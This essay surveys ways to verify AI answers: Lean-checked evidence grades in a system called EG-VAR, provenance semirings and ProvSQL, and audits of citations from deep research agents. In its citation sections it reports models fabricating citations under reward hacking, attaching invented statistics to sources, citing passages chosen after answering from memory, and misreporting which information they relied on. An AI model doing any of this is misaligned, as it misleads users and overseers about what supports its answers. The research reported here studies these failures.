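EG-VAR also has three lower grades of evidence: Supported, Plausible and Speculative. A rule can lower a grade but never raise it, so a conclusion can't rank above its weakest premise. If a table is out of date and its figures drop to Supported, any conclusion that depends on them is Supported at best. This stops a model's guess from being treated as a fact after a few steps. Ren compares this graded evidence to the terms of justification logic, which also keep the reason attached to the claim.

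Anyone with the proof file, the lifts and the log of tool calls can repeat the check without running the model. An auditor has to read about 1,000 lines of EG-VAR's Lean code. But the guarantee also relies on the software that runs the tools and issues the tokens, and its main file alone has more than 4,400 lines.

Ren first tested the system on 120 questions about tables from TableBench, and then on tables with one or two altered values. Some changes were extreme, such as an Italian GDP of $50, and others were subtle. The table gives the number of correct answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6. For altered tables, an answer is correct if it matches the altered value.

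| Set-up | Original tables (of 120) | Extreme changes (of 20) | Subtle changes (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the table, no tools | 107 | 16 | 10 |
| Model with the same tools as EG-VAR | 114 | 16 | 18 |
| EG-VAR | 120 | 20 | 20 |

In every error on the altered tables, the model gave the real-world answer instead of the one in the table. The kernel blocks these answers because no token supports the remembered value. The advantage depends on the model, though. Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, got 20 out of 20 on both sets of altered tables with tools alone.

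EG-VAR got a perfect score on the original tables, but it was given a correct formal version of each question, written in advance, while the model with tools had only the English. Some of the difference may therefore come from EG-VAR starting with the exact meaning of each question. When the language model had to translate the questions into Lean itself, 84.2% of the results were correct with Sonnet and 87.5% with Opus, a stronger Claude model. Both figures are below the 95% that Sonnet achieved with tools and no proofs.

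Translation errors explain only 3.3% of the Sonnet results (4 questions) and 1.7% of the Opus results (2 questions). In other cases the system abstained or gave up, the benchmark's own answer was wrong, or the question had more than one reading, even though Ren's pipeline had selected for unambiguous questions. On these figures, someone who only wants the most correct answers would do better with the plain tools. But when a proof fails in EG-VAR, the user sees an abstention, whereas the six wrong answers from the model with tools looked just like its other 114.

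A "Verified" label also depends on the source being right. One altered table lists Mont Blanc at 4,500 metres and Monte Rosa at 4,634. A system that passes this test will certify the false claim that Monte Rosa is higher. In the hospital, if a technician had swapped two samples, every layer would have worked as designed and the wrong dose would have been labelled Verified.

### The formalisation gap

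The main objection to this approach is that a checker tests a proof only against the formal statement. According to the Lean manual, a check is meaningful only if this statement corresponds to its intended informal meaning. The possible mismatch between the two is called the formalisation gap.

Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone formalises the sitagliptin rule with its limits swapped, so that it covers patients whose eGFR is at least 45 and below 30. No such patients exist, so Lean would accept a proof that they should all get 50 mg, and also a proof that they should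 all get 5,000 mg.

A machine-checked proof can also differ from the written argument it was meant to translate. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a wrong argument for a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The argument factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model used the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the resulting proof, which could be mistaken for a check of the original argument.

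They found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. One estimate in the written paper requires control of four more derivatives of a function than it provides. The matching Lean theorem requires five more, so it is weaker. A second estimate has a different bound and a different proof in Lean.

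This matters less to a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, because the Lean version still establishes it. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. But a mathematician who uses the paper's four-derivative estimate elsewhere is relying on something Lean never checked.

Advocates of formal proof can reply that the gap was already there and that formalisation shows where it is. A doctor reading an ordinary explanation may never find out that "poor kidney function" was ambiguous, whereas a formal explanation has a particular line that someone can read and correct. Ren makes this argument for EG-VAR, where mistranslated questions and disputed lifts become explicit items to audit. Auditing a lift once covers every later claim that uses it, but any error the auditor misses also affects all of those claims.

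The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, but a reader who trusts the checker and Mathlib has to understand only the statement, which takes two lines.

The reply is much weaker when the statement being proved is long. In the recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. Xena reports no one who claims to have checked all the important definitions.

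Having other AI systems do the audit has not worked reliably. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. It had used mainly AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who then looked at the results. Meta reported that it had formalised 56% of the target statements in one book, but one of these users couldn't find a formalised statement without a fatal error. This matters for EG-VAR because its lifts also come from a pipeline in which language models propose and criticise the rules, with some human supervision.

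Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. In their example, a text defines n as the smallest number for which some equation has no solution. If no such number exists, the definition is empty and a faithful translator should refuse. But Lean's operation for "smallest member" returns 0 for an empty set, so a careless translation compiles anyway. No program can determine in general whether such a number exists. This rules out a perfect automatic translator, but a person can still read one particular statement and see that it is right, which is all the reply requires.

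### Claims with no usable formal statement

EG-VAR abstains whenever a claim falls outside the lifts for its table. The population table, for example, has no lifts for relations between countries, so EG-VAR can't verify any claim about them. Many everyday claims would fall outside any set of rules.

The claim "this patient is too frail for surgery" is easy to write in Lean as a predicate called TooFrail, but a proof would need a rule for when the predicate applies. A hospital could define it as a score above 5 on a frailty scale, and Lean's kernel could then verify that the patient's score of 6 meets the definition. A surgeon who thinks the scale misjudges this patient would not be disputing anything the kernel checked. "The contract is fair" and "the review is mostly favourable" raise the same difficulty. Such claims can be formalised only after someone replaces the judgement with a definition,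 and the definition is usually what people disagree about.

Causes and forecasts are also hard to verify because records and model outputs don't establish them. A tool can confirm that a patient took a drug on Monday and had a rash on Tuesday, but the record doesn't show that the drug caused the rash. Lean could verify that a statistical model gives a 70% chance of recovery, but not that the patient's actual chance is 70%.

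Practical rules also have exceptions that nobody can list in full. The sitagliptin rule fails for patients with a serious allergy to the drug, and perhaps for others whom the label's writers never considered. A formal rule that omits these exceptions is false. Adding the condition "and nothing else about this patient matters" may make it true, but no tool can confirm that the condition holds. A Lean proof for the 50 mg dose would have to include as an axiom, on a doctor's authority, that the label's rule is right for this patient.

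## Provenance semirings: a claim carries a record of its sources

A proof that a patient should get 50 mg of sitagliptin still starts from a lab result and a dosing rule. Advocates of traceable sources want every result to come with its provenance, a record of its inputs and how the system combined them. A hospital that discovers a faulty blood test could then find every recommendation that depends on it and see which have other support.

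The standard theory of provenance comes from database research. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) labels each input fact with a variable. It multiplies the variables of facts that are used together in a derivation, then adds the products from alternative derivations. Each result then carries a polynomial in the variables of its sources, such as 2r² + rs.

### A result with three derivations

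Their example is a small table with three rows, which they label p, r and s.

| Label | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | a | b | c |
| r | d | b | e |
| s | f | g | e |

The query combines rows in pairs, and a row can pair with itself. It produces results in two ways:

- If two rows have the same entry in column B, it outputs the A entry of one and the C entry of the other.
- If two rows have the same entry in column C, it outputs the A entry of one with the C entry they share.

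Row r paired with itself produces the result (d, e) in both ways, which gives 2r². Rows r and s share the entry e in column C, so together they produce (d, e) once more, which adds rs. The total is 2r² + rs. A reader can tell from this polynomial alone that (d, e) has three derivations. Two use row r twice, and one uses r and s once each. By the same reasoning, the result (f, e) has the polynomial 2s² + rs.

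Database tables often contain duplicate rows. Suppose this table has five copies of row r and one of row s. Setting r = 5 and s = 1 gives 2 × 25 + 5 = 55, and running the query on that table also produces 55 copies of (d, e).

Setting a variable to 0 shows the effect of deleting its row without running the query again. With r = 0, the polynomial for (d, e) becomes 0, so that result has no derivation left. The polynomial for (f, e) becomes 2s², so that result remains.

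### Why the labels obey these laws

The labels have to follow certain rules of arithmetic. A commutative semiring is a set of values with an addition, a multiplication and two special values, 0 and 1, that satisfy these laws:

- The order and grouping of terms make no difference to a sum or a product.
- 0 + a = a and 1·a = a.
- 0·a = 0.
- a·(b + c) = a·b + a·c.

The whole numbers from 0 upwards form a commutative semiring, and so do polynomials with whole-number coefficients. Semirings do not require subtraction. In a provenance record, 0 marks an absent fact, and 1 marks a present fact that nobody wants to track.

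These laws are necessary because databases rarely run a query exactly as written. Given two tables of dosing rules, a database might merge them and then match the result with the lab records, or match each table with the records separately and then merge the results. Both plans return the same doses, and they should also return the same provenance, which requires the last law. Green and colleagues prove that the standard identities for rearranging queries hold for labelled tables exactly when the labels form a commutative semiring.

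The semiring laws do not include a + a = a and a·a = a, which hold for true and false but fail for counts, where two copies of a row differ from one. As a result, two queries that always return the same rows can have different polynomials (Senellart 2017, *Provenance and Probabilities in Relational Databases*). The polynomial describes one way of computing the result.

### One record for several questions

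Suppose the hospital also has its own guideline, which gives the same dose as the drug's label. Let r now stand for the label's rule, g for the guideline's rule and l for the lab result. The recommendation of 50 mg has two derivations, and its polynomial is rl + gl.

Polynomials have a property called universality. If we choose any commutative semiring and assign one of its values to each variable, there is exactly one way to extend the assignment to all polynomials while preserving addition, multiplication, 0 and 1. Green and colleagues show that evaluating the polynomial this way gives the same answer as running the query with those values from the start. A hospital can therefore compute rl + gl once and use it later for questions nobody had in mind at the time.

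| Question | Addition becomes | Multiplication becomes | Values of r, g, l | Answer for rl + gl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many derivations are there? | addition | multiplication | 1, 1, 1 | 2 |
| Does the dose follow from trusted sources alone? | or | and | yes, no, yes | yes |
| What clearance does a reader need? | the less restricted level | the more restricted level | public, secret, confidential | confidential |
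| How many minutes does the quickest check take? | the smaller number | addition | 2, 10, 5 | 7 |

The special values change with the question too. In the last row, an absent source has an infinite cost and an untracked one costs nothing. Tannen (2017), in *The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance*, applies the same method to the price of data. In his example, a buyer can get a result through either of two derivations, whose inputs cost $16 and $18, so the result costs $16.

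The polynomial contains less information than the justification logic term it resembles. Order matters in a justification term s·t, because s supports an implication and t supports the statement it applies to, whereas rl and lr are equal in a provenance semiring. The product shows that the dose depends on the label and the lab result together, but not the inference that connects them. A checker also needs the query, which it can rerun on the listed facts.

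### Double counting

Probabilities don't form a semiring of this kind, and treating them as if they did gives wrong answers. Suppose r, g and l are each independently correct with probability 0.9. Substituting 0.9 for each variable in rl + gl gives 1.62, which is not a probability.

Other errors are harder to notice. Green and colleagues consider a version of their table in which row r is present with probability 0.5 and row s with probability 0.1. Putting these numbers into 2r² + rs gives 0.55, which looks reasonable. But the correct probability of (d, e) is 0.5, because row r alone is enough to produce it and every derivation uses r.

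Both derivations of the dose need the lab result, so the probability that at least one holds can't exceed 0.9. Replacing addition with the rule for "at least one of two independent events", a + b − ab, still gives too high a value. Each derivation has probability 0.81, so the result is 0.81 + 0.81 − 0.81², or about 0.96.

The same rule applied to l(r + g) gives 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89, which is correct. But rl + gl and l(r + g) are the same polynomial. The rule gives them different values because it breaks the distributive law, so universality doesn't apply to it.

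The general method, which Senellart describes, first turns the polynomial into a Boolean formula by reading multiplication as "and" and addition as "or". The dose becomes "(r and l) or (g and l)". In Boolean logic, "l and l" is just l, so using a source twice has no extra effect. The next step is to go through every combination of correct and incorrect sources and add up the probabilities of those that make the formula true. Three of the eight combinations do:

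- All three sources are correct: 0.729.
- Only the guideline is wrong: 0.081.
- Only the label is wrong: 0.081.

The total is 0.891. The difference from 0.96 grows with the number of derivations. If ten rules used this one lab result, treating their derivations as independent would give more than 0.9999999, while the correct figure would still be below 0.9.

The number of combinations doubles with every source, and computing such probabilities exactly is intractable in general. The computation is easy when the formula can be written so that each source appears only once, as in l(r + g), but the formula for "at least two of these three sources are correct" can't be written that way. For harder cases, programs can rewrite the formula so that no two alternatives are ever true together and then add their probabilities, or estimate the answer by sampling.

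Some semirings produce confidence scores that are easy to mistake for probabilities. The Viterbi semiring replaces addition with the maximum, so the dose scores 0.81. *Semiring Evaluation*, the manual for the provenance program ProvSQL, explains that this keeps only the most likely derivation, whereas a probability takes all of them into account.

Even the Boolean method depends on how people assign the variables. If the guideline's rule was copied from the label, g should be replaced by r, so the polynomial becomes 2rl and the probability falls to 0.81. Similarly, documents that all take their figure from one lab should share the variable l, because separate variables would make them look like independent confirmations. The algebra handles shared sources correctly once someone has identified them, but it can't detect copying.

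### Lineage, why-provenance and how-provenance

Many systems keep less than the full polynomial. The two results from the table above show what they lose.

| Record | For (d, e) | For (f, e) | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage | {r, s} | {r, s} | every row that any derivation uses |
| Why-provenance | {r} or {r, s} | {s} or {r, s} | each set of rows that is enough for a derivation |
| How-provenance | 2r² + rs | 2s² + rs | the number of derivations and how often each uses a row |

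Green and colleagues call the flat set in the first row "why-provenance", but later authors usually call it "lineage" and use "why-provenance" for the sets of rows.

The two results have the same lineage, but if row s turns out to be wrong, (d, e) still follows from the remaining rows and (f, e) doesn't. The lineage of the dose, {r, g, l}, likewise doesn't show that the recommendation would hold without the guideline but not without the lab result. A list of references under a chatbot's answer has the same limit, since it is at best a lineage.

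Why-provenance is enough to work out the effect of deleting a source. It can be shortened further by dropping {r, s} when {r} is also listed, because r alone supports the claim. Probability calculations need only this shorter form. Counting derivations requires the polynomial's coefficients. If each use of a source costs money, calculating the total also requires the exponents.

None of the three shows which cell a value came from. A doctor who asks where the figure 38 came from needs where-provenance, which links each value in a result to the input values it may have come from. Senellart notes that no semiring can express where-provenance, although a database can record it alongside the polynomial.

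### Withdrawing a belief

Decades earlier, artificial intelligence researchers had built systems that kept similar records so that programs could revise their conclusions. Doyle's *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* (1977) describes a program that stores a justification with each belief. When new information changes one belief, the program rechecks which dependent beliefs still have support, a step that justification logic lacks. If the lab withdraws the eGFR of 38, the program withdraws the 50 mg dose unless another justification supports it.

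Doyle also lets a belief depend on the absence of another belief. A program could accept that the label's rule suits this patient as long as it has no reason to believe that the patient is allergic to the drug. If an allergy were reported, the program would withdraw its conclusion about the dose. The program can therefore use defeasible reasons without proving that no exception applies, but it can only react to exceptions that somebody has linked to the rule.

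Systems of this type mark each belief as in or out and keep one consistent set of beliefs at a time. The system in *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) instead labels each belief with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. For the dose, these are {r, l} and {g, l}, the same as its why-provenance. To determine whether the dose holds in a given situation, the system only checks whether the situation includes one of these sets.

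This design handles contradictions well. Suppose two tests of the same blood sample give eGFRs of 38 and 53. The system stores this pair of results as a "nogood", a set of assumptions that can't all hold. It keeps the 50 mg dose under the first result and the 100 mg dose under the second, and conclusions that use neither test are unaffected. In the basic justification logic J, by contrast, the same conflict yields a reason for any dose. De Kleer's system doesn't choose between the two tests, but it shows the doctor which conclusions depend on that choice.

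De Kleer had used the idea to find faults in electronic circuits. His program assumed that each component worked and predicted the measurements. When a measurement contradicted a prediction, the program could use the assumptions behind that prediction to produce a short list of components that might be broken. A hospital that discovered a wrong dose could similarly use its provenance record to list the sources that might be wrong.

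### Facts that are absent

The original polynomials can't express a reason like "no allergy on file". They are for queries without negation, where adding a fact can create derivations but never remove one. Under the label's exclusion, however, one new allergy record should cancel the recommendation.

One solution adds a restricted subtraction called monus. For counts, it is a − b, or 0 if that would be negative. For Boolean formulas, it is "a and not b". But *On the Impact of Provenance Semiring Theory* (Senellart, 2024) reports that multiplication doesn't always distribute over monus, and that ordinary polynomials are no longer universal once monus is added to the semiring.

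Grädel and Tannen (2024), in *Provenance Analysis and Semiring Semantics for First-Order Logic*, instead give each fact a variable p for its presence and a dual variable p̄ for its absence, and set p·p̄ = 0 because no fact is both present and absent. They rewrite the claim so that "not" applies only to single facts, then add and multiply as before. If ā stands for the absence of an allergy record, and the guideline has the same exclusion as the label, the dose's provenance becomes rlā + glā. When an allergy record turns up, ā becomes 0 and both derivations disappear.

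Their worked example is a graph with three points, a, b and c. We can read its arrows as wins between players. Players a and b have each beaten the other, b has beaten c, and there are no other wins. The claim is that no player is dominant, meaning that none has beaten both others without losing to either. Let p stand for a's win over b, t for b's win over a, and r̄ for the absence of a win by a over c. Player b isn't dominant because of p, and a isn't dominant because of either t or r̄. Player c isn't dominant because it has no wins, and they choose not to track the source of at least one of these absences. The two smallest explanations are therefore pt and pr̄.

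The same polynomial can be used with the Viterbi semiring. With confidence 0.9 in p, 0.2 in t and 0.6 in r̄, the claim scores 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Leaving both members of a pair open also makes it possible to look for the combinations of facts that would make a claim true. These combinations help explain why an expected answer is missing and show what change to the data would produce it.

A claim that something is absent is only as reliable as the search behind it. A program can confirm that the hospital's database contains no allergy record for this patient, but the patient may still have an allergy that nobody wrote down. A careful record would therefore keep "no allergy on file" separate from "no allergy".

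### ProvSQL

ProvSQL, an extension for the PostgreSQL database system, implements these methods. Pierre Senellart and colleagues have developed it since 2016. It gives each row of a tracked table a random identifier and rewrites queries to compute an extra column with the provenance of each result. The user can then ask for a count, a security level, a cost, a probability or the polynomial itself.

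Polynomials can become unmanageable when written out in full. Grädel and Tannen give a product of n brackets, each with two variables, that expands to 2ⁿ terms, so twenty brackets produce more than a million. ProvSQL therefore stores provenance as a circuit, a network of additions and multiplications in which results can share parts. For the dose, it can store l(r + g) without expanding it.

Tracking provenance adds work to every query, though Senellart describes the overhead as relatively low. Tannen puts it at about 30% in ORCHESTRA, an earlier system. An overhead of that size would hardly matter when looking up one patient's dose.

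The range of queries ProvSQL supports has grown quickly. Its *Changelog* (2026) lists support for recursive queries, which apply a rule repeatedly, among the additions in May. In 2024 Senellart had thought this unlikely in the near future. Such a query could trace a figure copied through a chain of documents. Window functions, which compute things like running totals, still work, but ProvSQL displays a warning that it doesn't record the provenance of the computed value.

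According to ProvSQL's release page, the project also has a library of machine-checked Lean proofs covering the query rewriting and the theory of circuits and probabilities. These proofs don't guarantee that the whole program is free of bugs. The May update fixed a simplification step that could duplicate a shared input and make some probabilities too high, the double counting that the Boolean form is meant to prevent. Another fix addressed database sessions that could silently stop tracking provenance and return results without a provenance column. A recipient who relies on provenance should therefore reject results that arrive without it.

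### The model in the middle of the pipeline

ProvSQL can follow a fact through a query because a query has explicit steps with known meanings. A language model's answer comes from a forward pass rather than a database query. A forward pass is the calculation that turns the model's input into an output using billions of learned numbers called weights.

A neural network's forward pass partly resembles a database query. *Provenance, Semirings, and K-Relations* (Suciu, 2026) shows that multiplying two matrices has the same sum-of-products form as combining two tables, and forward passes consist largely of matrix multiplications. Someone could in principle give every weight a variable. But networks also apply functions between the multiplications that can't be built from addition and multiplication alone. Weights can also be negative, so one contribution can cancel another, whereas in the semirings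 that Grädel and Tannen use, an additional derivation never reduces the value of a result.

The record would be nearly useless even without these obstacles. Almost every answer would depend on a large share of the weights, so different answers would have similar lineages. A reader also couldn't look up whether a weight is true, the way a pharmacist can look up a lab result.

The practical alternative is to treat the model as another source. Suppose a model reads a scanned letter and extracts an eGFR of 38. Let d stand for the letter and m for the model's reading. The eGFR has the provenance dm, and the dose under the label's rule has rdm. If the hospital later finds that the model misreads scans, it can set m to 0 and get a list of every recommendation to check again. If the model reads many letters, each reading should have its own variable, so staff can withdraw one mistake without discarding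 the rest. A shared variable for the model can cover faults that affect all its readings.

But m is a leaf, and the product dm shows only that the model had the letter in its input, not that the model used it. In Ren's tests with altered tables, a model sometimes gave the real-world value instead of the figure in the table. A pipeline record would have listed the table as the source of those answers too. Citation audits can catch such errors by comparing an answer with the passage it cites. When the passage agrees with what the model learned in training, an auditor could rerun the model with the figure removed or changed and see whether the answer changes.

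## The case for citations and how often cited sources support the claim

Most AI products already attach citations to their answers as justification. The usual technique is retrieval-augmented generation. A search program finds passages that seem relevant to a question, and the model writes an answer with those passages in its input, marking each sentence with the passage that supposedly supports it.

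Citations work for ordinary prose. A chatbot can write that a play's reviews were mostly favourable and link to them, without anyone having to define "mostly favourable" in Lean. Readers need no special tools to check the source. A nurse who doubts the 50 mg dose can open the sitagliptin label at section 2.2 and find the rule for an eGFR of 38. Anthropic's developer interface can point to the exact characters in a source document, as Onweller, Lumer and colleagues note in *Cited but Not Verified* (2026). In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), Wallat, Heuss and colleagues concede that citations don't necessarily stop a model from making things up, but argue that they make its claims easier to verify.

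In 2022, Menick and colleagues trained a model, GopherCite, to support its answers with quotes. In 2023, Gao and colleagues published ALCE, a benchmark whose citation format became the standard.

A citation links a claim to a passage but doesn't explain how the passage supports the claim. The reader has to judge whether it does, and most citation failures are cases where the passage doesn't support the claim.

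### Precision and recall

Citation precision is the share of citations whose source supports the sentence citing it. Citation recall is the share of statements needing a source that cite one supporting them. Suppose a chatbot's answer about the patient contains five statements that need a source.

| Statement | Cited source | Does it support the statement? |
|---|---|---|
| The usual dose is 100 mg | label | yes |
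| The dose is 50 mg at an eGFR of 38 | label | yes |
| The dose is 25 mg at an eGFR of 20 | label | yes |
| This patient's eGFR is 38 | none | |
| The drug is safe with this patient's other medicines | dosing section of the label | no |

Three of the four citations support their statements, so precision is 75%. Citations support three of the five statements, so recall is 60%. If the chatbot dropped the bad citation, precision would rise to 100%, but recall would stay at 60% because the answer would still contain two unsupported statements.

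Some researchers define citation precision differently. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, counts a citation towards precision if its source is on a list of the right papers, whether or not that source supports the sentence.

### Working links and unsupported claims

In May 2026 Onweller and colleagues published an audit of 14 models working as deep research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write a long report with links. The agents answered questions from a set of 130. A program extracted each claim with its link, fetched the page and applied three tests:

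- Link works: the page loads.
- Relevant page: a language model judges that the page, cut to 5,000 characters, is on the same topic as the claim.
- Facts supported: a language model judges that the page supports the claim's specific facts, numbers and dates.

| Model | Questions answered with valid citations | Link works | Relevant page | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 99% | 96% | 77% |
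| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 99% | 90% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Codex | 100% | 97% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 99% | 88% | 52% |
| Pixtral Large | 17% | 100% | 65% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 95% | 83% | 45% |
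| GPT-5 Mini | 100% | 99% | 87% | 39% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30% | 81% | 61% | 34% |
| OSS-120B | 40% | 84% | 69% | 24% |

So a reader who clicks a link from one of the leading models will almost always reach a real page on the right topic, but about half the time that page won't support the claim. Stronger models have come out since, but they won't necessarily cite better. Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse than Opus 4.5 on the third test, and GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2.

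A claim that fails the third test may still be true, because the judge rejects claims that the page doesn't mention or leaves uncertain, as well as those it contradicts. Claims may also fail unfairly because the extraction program applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though the citation may be meant for only the last one.

Onweller and colleagues found that sources supported a smaller share of two models' claims when the models were allowed more tool calls, such as searches. With a limit of two calls, the sources supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With a limit of ten, they supported 46% and 74%, and with a limit of 150, 17% and 58%. The average drop between the limits of two and 150 was 42 percentage points, though at least 92% of links still worked and led to relevant pages.

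Onweller and colleagues think the models fail to track which fact came from which source. Another possible cause is that a model with many sources reads less of each one. When Chaganti gave a small model 1,500 characters of each retrieved source instead of 400, the share of cited claims that their sources supported rose from 45% to 58%. Rewriting the draft or reattaching its citations afterwards also raised this share, but the model then cited fewer of the right papers.

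Training can make citations worse too. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) finds that rewarding a model for including citations, without checking that they exist, selects for fabricated ones. The study didn't test any closed frontier models.

### Which agent made the mistake

A deep research system often consists of several agents. Searchers summarise web pages, researchers turn the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. A citation can get lost at any of these points. In August 2026 Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through three open-source systems by comparing each agent's output only with what that agent had received. They distinguish four errors:

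- The agent's input doesn't support the sentence (a hallucination).
- The sentence relies on input that had no citation.
- The input had a citation, but the agent dropped it.
- The agent kept some of the citations the sentence needs but not all.

| System | Citation recall of final reports | Errors that began with the orchestrator | Errors that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | about 31% |
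| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, often attached invented statistics to sources that didn't contain them. Most errors in the other two systems were lost or incomplete citations, which are easier to repair because the support existed somewhere in the pipeline.

The figures for the orchestrator probably overstate its share of the errors. In AI-Q, it made mistakes in 31% of the sentences tested, compared with 71% for the researcher. Much of what the researcher writes never reaches the report, which explains part of the difference. But the tracing also starts at the orchestrator and stops at the first error it finds, so if both agents mishandled the same claim, it counts only the orchestrator's error.

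Hirsch and colleagues then tried two simple fixes on AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator excerpts from the original pages in place of the researcher's notes, and the other told it not to use information without a citation. Each raised recall from about 65% to 70%. The standard errors were three to four points, so that gain could be partly luck. Precision rose from 88% to 94% with the excerpts and to 91% with the instruction.

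Both audits used language models as judges, but a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, used people. Journalists from public broadcasters rated more than 3,000 AI answers to questions about the news and found a significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing problems, which include missing citations as well as wrong ones, were the most common and affected 31% of answers. The rate of sourcing problems was 72% for Gemini and below 25% for ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity.

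These were free versions from last year, and the journalists worked for organisations with a stake in how chatbots use their reporting. On questions about BBC news, the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% to 37% since an earlier study, ASIS International reports.

### Citations chosen after the answer

A cited source can support a claim even if the model didn't use it to produce the claim. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the capital of Germany. The model answers "Berlin" from its training, then cites whichever retrieved page agrees. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. They count a citation as faithful only if the page supports the statement and helped produce it. The difference matters most on disputed questions, where readers may take the citation as a sign that the model weighed the evidence.

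Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalisation in Command R+, a model trained to give cited answers. They took a short phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different passage and asked the question again. The model cited the altered passage for that phrase in 57% of cases when the passage was relevant but hadn't been cited before, and in 12% when it came from a random document.

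Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model and found lower rates, from 2.9% to 14.8% depending on the set of questions. In one case the model answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon instead. They also tested three versions of the model that developers had trained to search and answer correctly. None cited more faithfully, and one was slightly worse.

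This test shows that a few matching words can lead the model to cite a passage. It doesn't show that the answer came from memory, since the model may well have used the Ledger article the first time. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that the cartoon summary contained the words once they added them, so the model may have been following the instruction to answer from the passages.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether models took their claims from the retrieved passages or from memory. They picked a number, such as a year, that appeared in both the model's answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. If the model gave the false number, it had used the passages, but if it repeated the original, they concluded that it had relied on memory. Across six open models with up to 14 billion parameters, 1.2%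 to 15.7% of the claims they could classify came from memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same share as for other claims.

The rates depend on how wrong the false number is. For the largest model, shifting dates by two to five years gave 8.5%, while shifting them by more than a century gave 17.6%. A model that ignores a page dating an Olympic Games to 1850 may have read the page and rejected the date for good reason. In about a quarter of this model's records, the answer included the false date, the date from its training and a warning that the source looked wrong.

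Abbas and colleagues also found that programs for checking whether a passage supports a claim couldn't identify which claims came from a model's memory. They attribute this to the model choosing a passage that agrees with its remembered answer, so the check succeeds. This is a good explanation for unaltered passages, but in this experiment the programs read altered passages that contained a different number from the claim, and they still failed to detect the conflict. The result therefore also shows that these programs are poor at comparing numbers.

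*ProvenAI* (2026) describes an answer that passed a citation audit perfectly because it cited exactly the right two documents. When the researchers removed documents one at a time, one of the two cited documents had little influence, while removing any of seven uncited ones changed the answer or its citations.

The evidence on frontier models is less direct. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 0.417 for citation faithfulness when many of the retrieved passages were irrelevant, while a pipeline built to correct citations scored 0.758. The researchers conclude that frontier models answered mostly from memory. But a model that misread its sources would also score badly, because the score measures whether the cited text supports the answer.

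Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested whether the information models report using actually affects their answers. They gave eleven frontier models questions along with a user's suggested answer and asked them to list any information they had relied on. They then removed the suggestion to see whether the answer changed. When the suggestion had made the difference, nine of the models listed it in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini listed it in 71%, but also listed it in 65% of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference.

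Zhou and colleagues then trained smaller models on the results of such removal tests. One model's accuracy at reporting what it had relied on rose from 0.49, chance level, to 0.86. The same training hardly helped with information in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model.

### When a model's opinion becomes an observation

Hirsch and colleagues found that MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the system's own notes instead of the original documents. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) describe a more general version of this problem in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*. Agents call tools such as databases and calculators, but a tool can also be another language model with a name like "risk expert". Many agent frameworks treat every tool result the same way, so a guess by the second model is recorded as an observation. Romanchuk and Bondar call this semantic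 laundering.

Suppose a hospital's agent asks a "kidney expert" tool whether half the usual dose is right. The tool passes the question to a second model, which hasn't seen the lab record and replies that the patient's kidney function is reduced. The log then lists the dose as confirmed by an expert tool.

Romanchuk and Bondar propose sorting tools into three classes:

- Observers return facts about the outside world, as sensors and database queries do. Their results can count as observations.
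- Computations transform existing observations by fixed rules, for example by sorting or filtering them. Their results can count too.
- Generators produce new statements, as language models do. Their results can't count as observations.

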